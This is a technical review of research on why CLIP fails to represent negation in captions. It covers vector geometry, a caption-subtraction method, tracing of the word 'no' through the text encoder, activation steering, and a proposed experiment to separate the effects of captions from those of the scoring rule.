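The third condition compares captions with captions, but CLIP's usual tasks compare captions with images. An example with three concepts shows the difference. Let "dog", "cat" and "car" be unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. In the first row below, the vector for "not a dog" is the exact opposite of the one for "dog". The second row uses an alternative, explained underneath.

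| Vector for "not a dog" | Dog image | Cat image | Car image | Similarity to "not a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of "dog" | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposite of "dog", tilted | −0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The opposite vector ranks both images without a dog above the one with a dog, as a user would want. It also works for multiple choice, since "not a dog" scores 0.5 for the cat image, ahead of "a dog" at −0.5 and "not a cat" at −1. A model could therefore violate the third condition and still answer all such questions correctly. The condition would matter for a task such as grouping captions by meaning.

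The tilted vectors in the table satisfy all three conditions. The three concepts lie in a plane, so a space with three or more dimensions has a direction *u* perpendicular to all of them. For every concept *x*, the tilted vector for "not *x*" is (−*x* + *u*)/√2. The images have no component along *u*, so their scores shrink but keep the same order. Any two negated captions share *u*, which raises their dot product to (*x · y* + 1)/2, or 0.25 here, compared with −0.5 for the plain captions.

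The same construction works for more concepts, because *M* evenly spread vectors occupy only *M* − 1 dimensions and Kang and colleagues assume that the space has at least *M*. They prove that the vector maximising one particular expression fails the third condition, but other vectors satisfy all three. The proof therefore doesn't show that CLIP's geometry rules out negation, though their separate arguments about attributes and spatial relations may still hold.

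The sphere limits how high a negated caption can score. "Not a cat" is true of almost every image, and no single vector can be close to almost every image. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues calculate that if the embeddings of *m* unrelated images are at right angles to one another, a caption can't have a dot product above 1/√*m* with all of them. For 100 images, that limit is 0.1. They infer that no vector can separate cats from everything else by a fixed margin, but this doesn't follow, because cat images can score below zero. The opposite of the "cat" vector gives cat images −1 and unrelated images 0, so it ranks the right images first even though their scores are low.

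The same holds for real images. If a linear probe can detect cats from CLIP's image vectors, reversing its weights gives a probe that detects their absence. Scaled to a length of 1, the reversed weights are a point on CLIP's sphere where the text encoder could have placed "not a cat". This works for any object that a linear probe can detect from the image vectors.

### A single vector that works

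Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues provide the best evidence that such vectors exist, although they present their method as an alternative to representing negation with a single vector. A language model splits a caption such as "a dog but not a cat" into "a dog" and "a cat". CLIP's unchanged text encoder turns these into two vectors, *a* and *c*, with an angle *θ* between them. The new caption vector is

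[sin(*φ* + *θ*/2) *a* − sin(*φ* − *θ*/2) *c*] / sin *θ*,

where *φ* determines how large a region around each vector counts as belonging to the concept. (The study's main formula has a plus sign in the middle, but its pseudocode subtracts, as the geometry requires.) With *θ* at 30 degrees and *φ* at 26, the result is about 1.3*a* − 0.4*c*. In effect, the method takes "a dog" and subtracts some of "a cat". It then scales the result to a length of 1 and compares it with images by the ordinary dot product.

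This raised CLIP's score on the COCO multiple-choice questions from 39.2 to 66.3 per cent without changing CLIP itself. On questions with a negated answer, the score rose from 6.6 to 71.8 per cent, more than twice that of the model trained on tens of millions of captions. The sphere therefore contained much better caption vectors than the ones the text encoder produced.

The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers trained the language model on small parts of the benchmark's data and tuned the size of the regions for each dataset, though other sizes within their recommended range lowered the score by at most about 3 points. The language model also identifies what the caption negates, so the result shows what is possible with CLIP's image embeddings and dot product, but not that its text encoder could learn to do the same.

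Kang and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the scoring rule. Their system compares every token of the caption with every patch of the image, and a small network turns the table of similarities into a score. On the COCO questions it reached 48.6 per cent, compared with 41.5 per cent for the CLIP model it was built on. The subtraction method reached 68.1 per cent with a CLIP model of the same size, so the ordinary dot product did not cause the low scores.

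It is also unclear how much of the gain from 41.5 to 48.6 came from the new scoring rule, because the data had changed as well. The small network had trained on captions with "but not", "and no" and "without". A version trained on artificial images scored only 38.8. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on the same data wasn't enough, but they report this only for spatial tasks.

### Where the text encoder keeps "no"

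If good vectors exist, the text encoder must either lose the negation or fail to use it. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024), Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt traced the word "no" through the encoder's 12 layers. They ran the encoder on a caption such as "There are no giraffes", copied one activation from that run into a run on "There are some giraffes", and measured how much of the difference between the two captions' image-match scores this reproduced. In layers 0 to 3, only the activation at "no" had much effect. At layer 4 the effect moved to the caption's last two tokens, and from layer 8 on it was concentrated at the last token, which supplies the caption's vector. Llama also copies information about "not" to later words in its early layers.

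The tracing covered captions that CLIP had judged correctly by a clear margin. Across the whole test, CLIP was right in only 68.6 per cent of cases. The attention heads that responded to "no" behaved similarly whether CLIP was right or wrong, so the errors seem to arise in how the encoder uses their signal. Quantmeyer and colleagues say that their methods can't explain why CLIP succeeds only some of the time. CLIP also did better when the object took up more of the image, a factor unrelated to language.

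Sammani and colleagues looked for a general direction for negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the negated captions from the originals, using the activation at the last token. By layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99 per cent of the time in all three CLIP models they tested. This shows only that the presence of a negation can be detected from the encoder's activations. An untrained text encoder might also do well on this test, but the study didn't test one.

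The researchers then tested whether strengthening this signal would help. Let *h* be the activation at the last token, |*h*| its length and *w* the classifier's direction, scaled to a length of 1. At every layer, they replaced *h* with

0.87*h* + 0.13|*h*|*w*.

Steering raised the share of queries with a correct top image from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent on a set of 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The model fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues reached 53.1 per cent. Sammani and colleagues say that steering beat all the alternatives, but the fine-tuned model found slightly more correct top images than steering did when either of two smaller models judged the results.

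They also tested unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper. Steering raised CLIP's share of correct top images from 0.60 to 0.80, while two fine-tuned models scored 0.50. They interpret the lower score as a sign that fine-tuning made those models less robust. But the test has only ten queries, so steering got two more right than the original CLIP, and each fine-tuned model got one fewer.

It isn't clear why steering works. The added direction is the same for every query, so it contains no information about whether to exclude a fridge or a cashier. Adding it only to the final caption vector would favour the same images every time, perhaps emptier scenes. But the researchers also added it in earlier layers, so later layers may have combined the stronger negation signal with the object. Steering only the last layer or steering along random directions would help to distinguish these possibilities,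 but the study reports neither test.

### Whether the two explanations conflict

Kang and colleagues ask whether CLIP could represent negation perfectly, while Park and colleagues ask why it now represents negation so badly. Even if the impossibility proof were sound, better captions could still produce large gains, because a limit on perfection does little to explain why a model scores 39 per cent instead of 66.

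The evidence suggests that the text encoder causes that part of the gap. Retraining it improved the results with the same images and dot product, and the subtraction method improved them further without retraining anything in CLIP. It is less clear how much the captions contributed to the encoder's failure. The control with the original captions shows that negated captions help, but CLIP's training objective may also have made the encoder less likely to use the word "not".

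*Bi-MCQ* (2026) suggests that the errors remaining after fine-tuning stem from how CLIP relates images to text, as well as from scarce data. These errors could equally come from narrow training captions or from starting with a model that had already learned to ignore "not". CLIP's single-vector architecture may still make negation somewhat harder to learn.

An experiment that needs fairly little compute would measure how much the geometry limits the current model. For each negated caption, researchers could search for the vector that best separates matching images from the rest, then test it on new images. If these vectors scored close to 100 per cent, the dot product would not be the obstacle to handling negation. The result would not show whether a text encoder can learn to produce such vectors.

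To find that out, researchers would have to train four models from scratch in a crossed design, using the same images and encoders of the same size. Two models would learn from ordinary captions, and two from captions that accurately state what is absent. For the second two, each batch would also include a version of each caption without the negation, and training would not penalize a caption for matching other images it correctly describes. In each pair, one model would compare image and caption embeddings by dot product, and the other would compare caption tokens with image patches. Researchers would then test all four on objects that were never negated in the training captions.

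If the captions are the main cause, both models trained on the better captions should do well and both trained on ordinary captions should fail. If the scoring rule is the main cause, the dot-product model should level off well below the other model even with the better captions, and adding more of those captions should not close the gap. Retraining all four models with the usual penalty would show how much of the failure comes from the objective.
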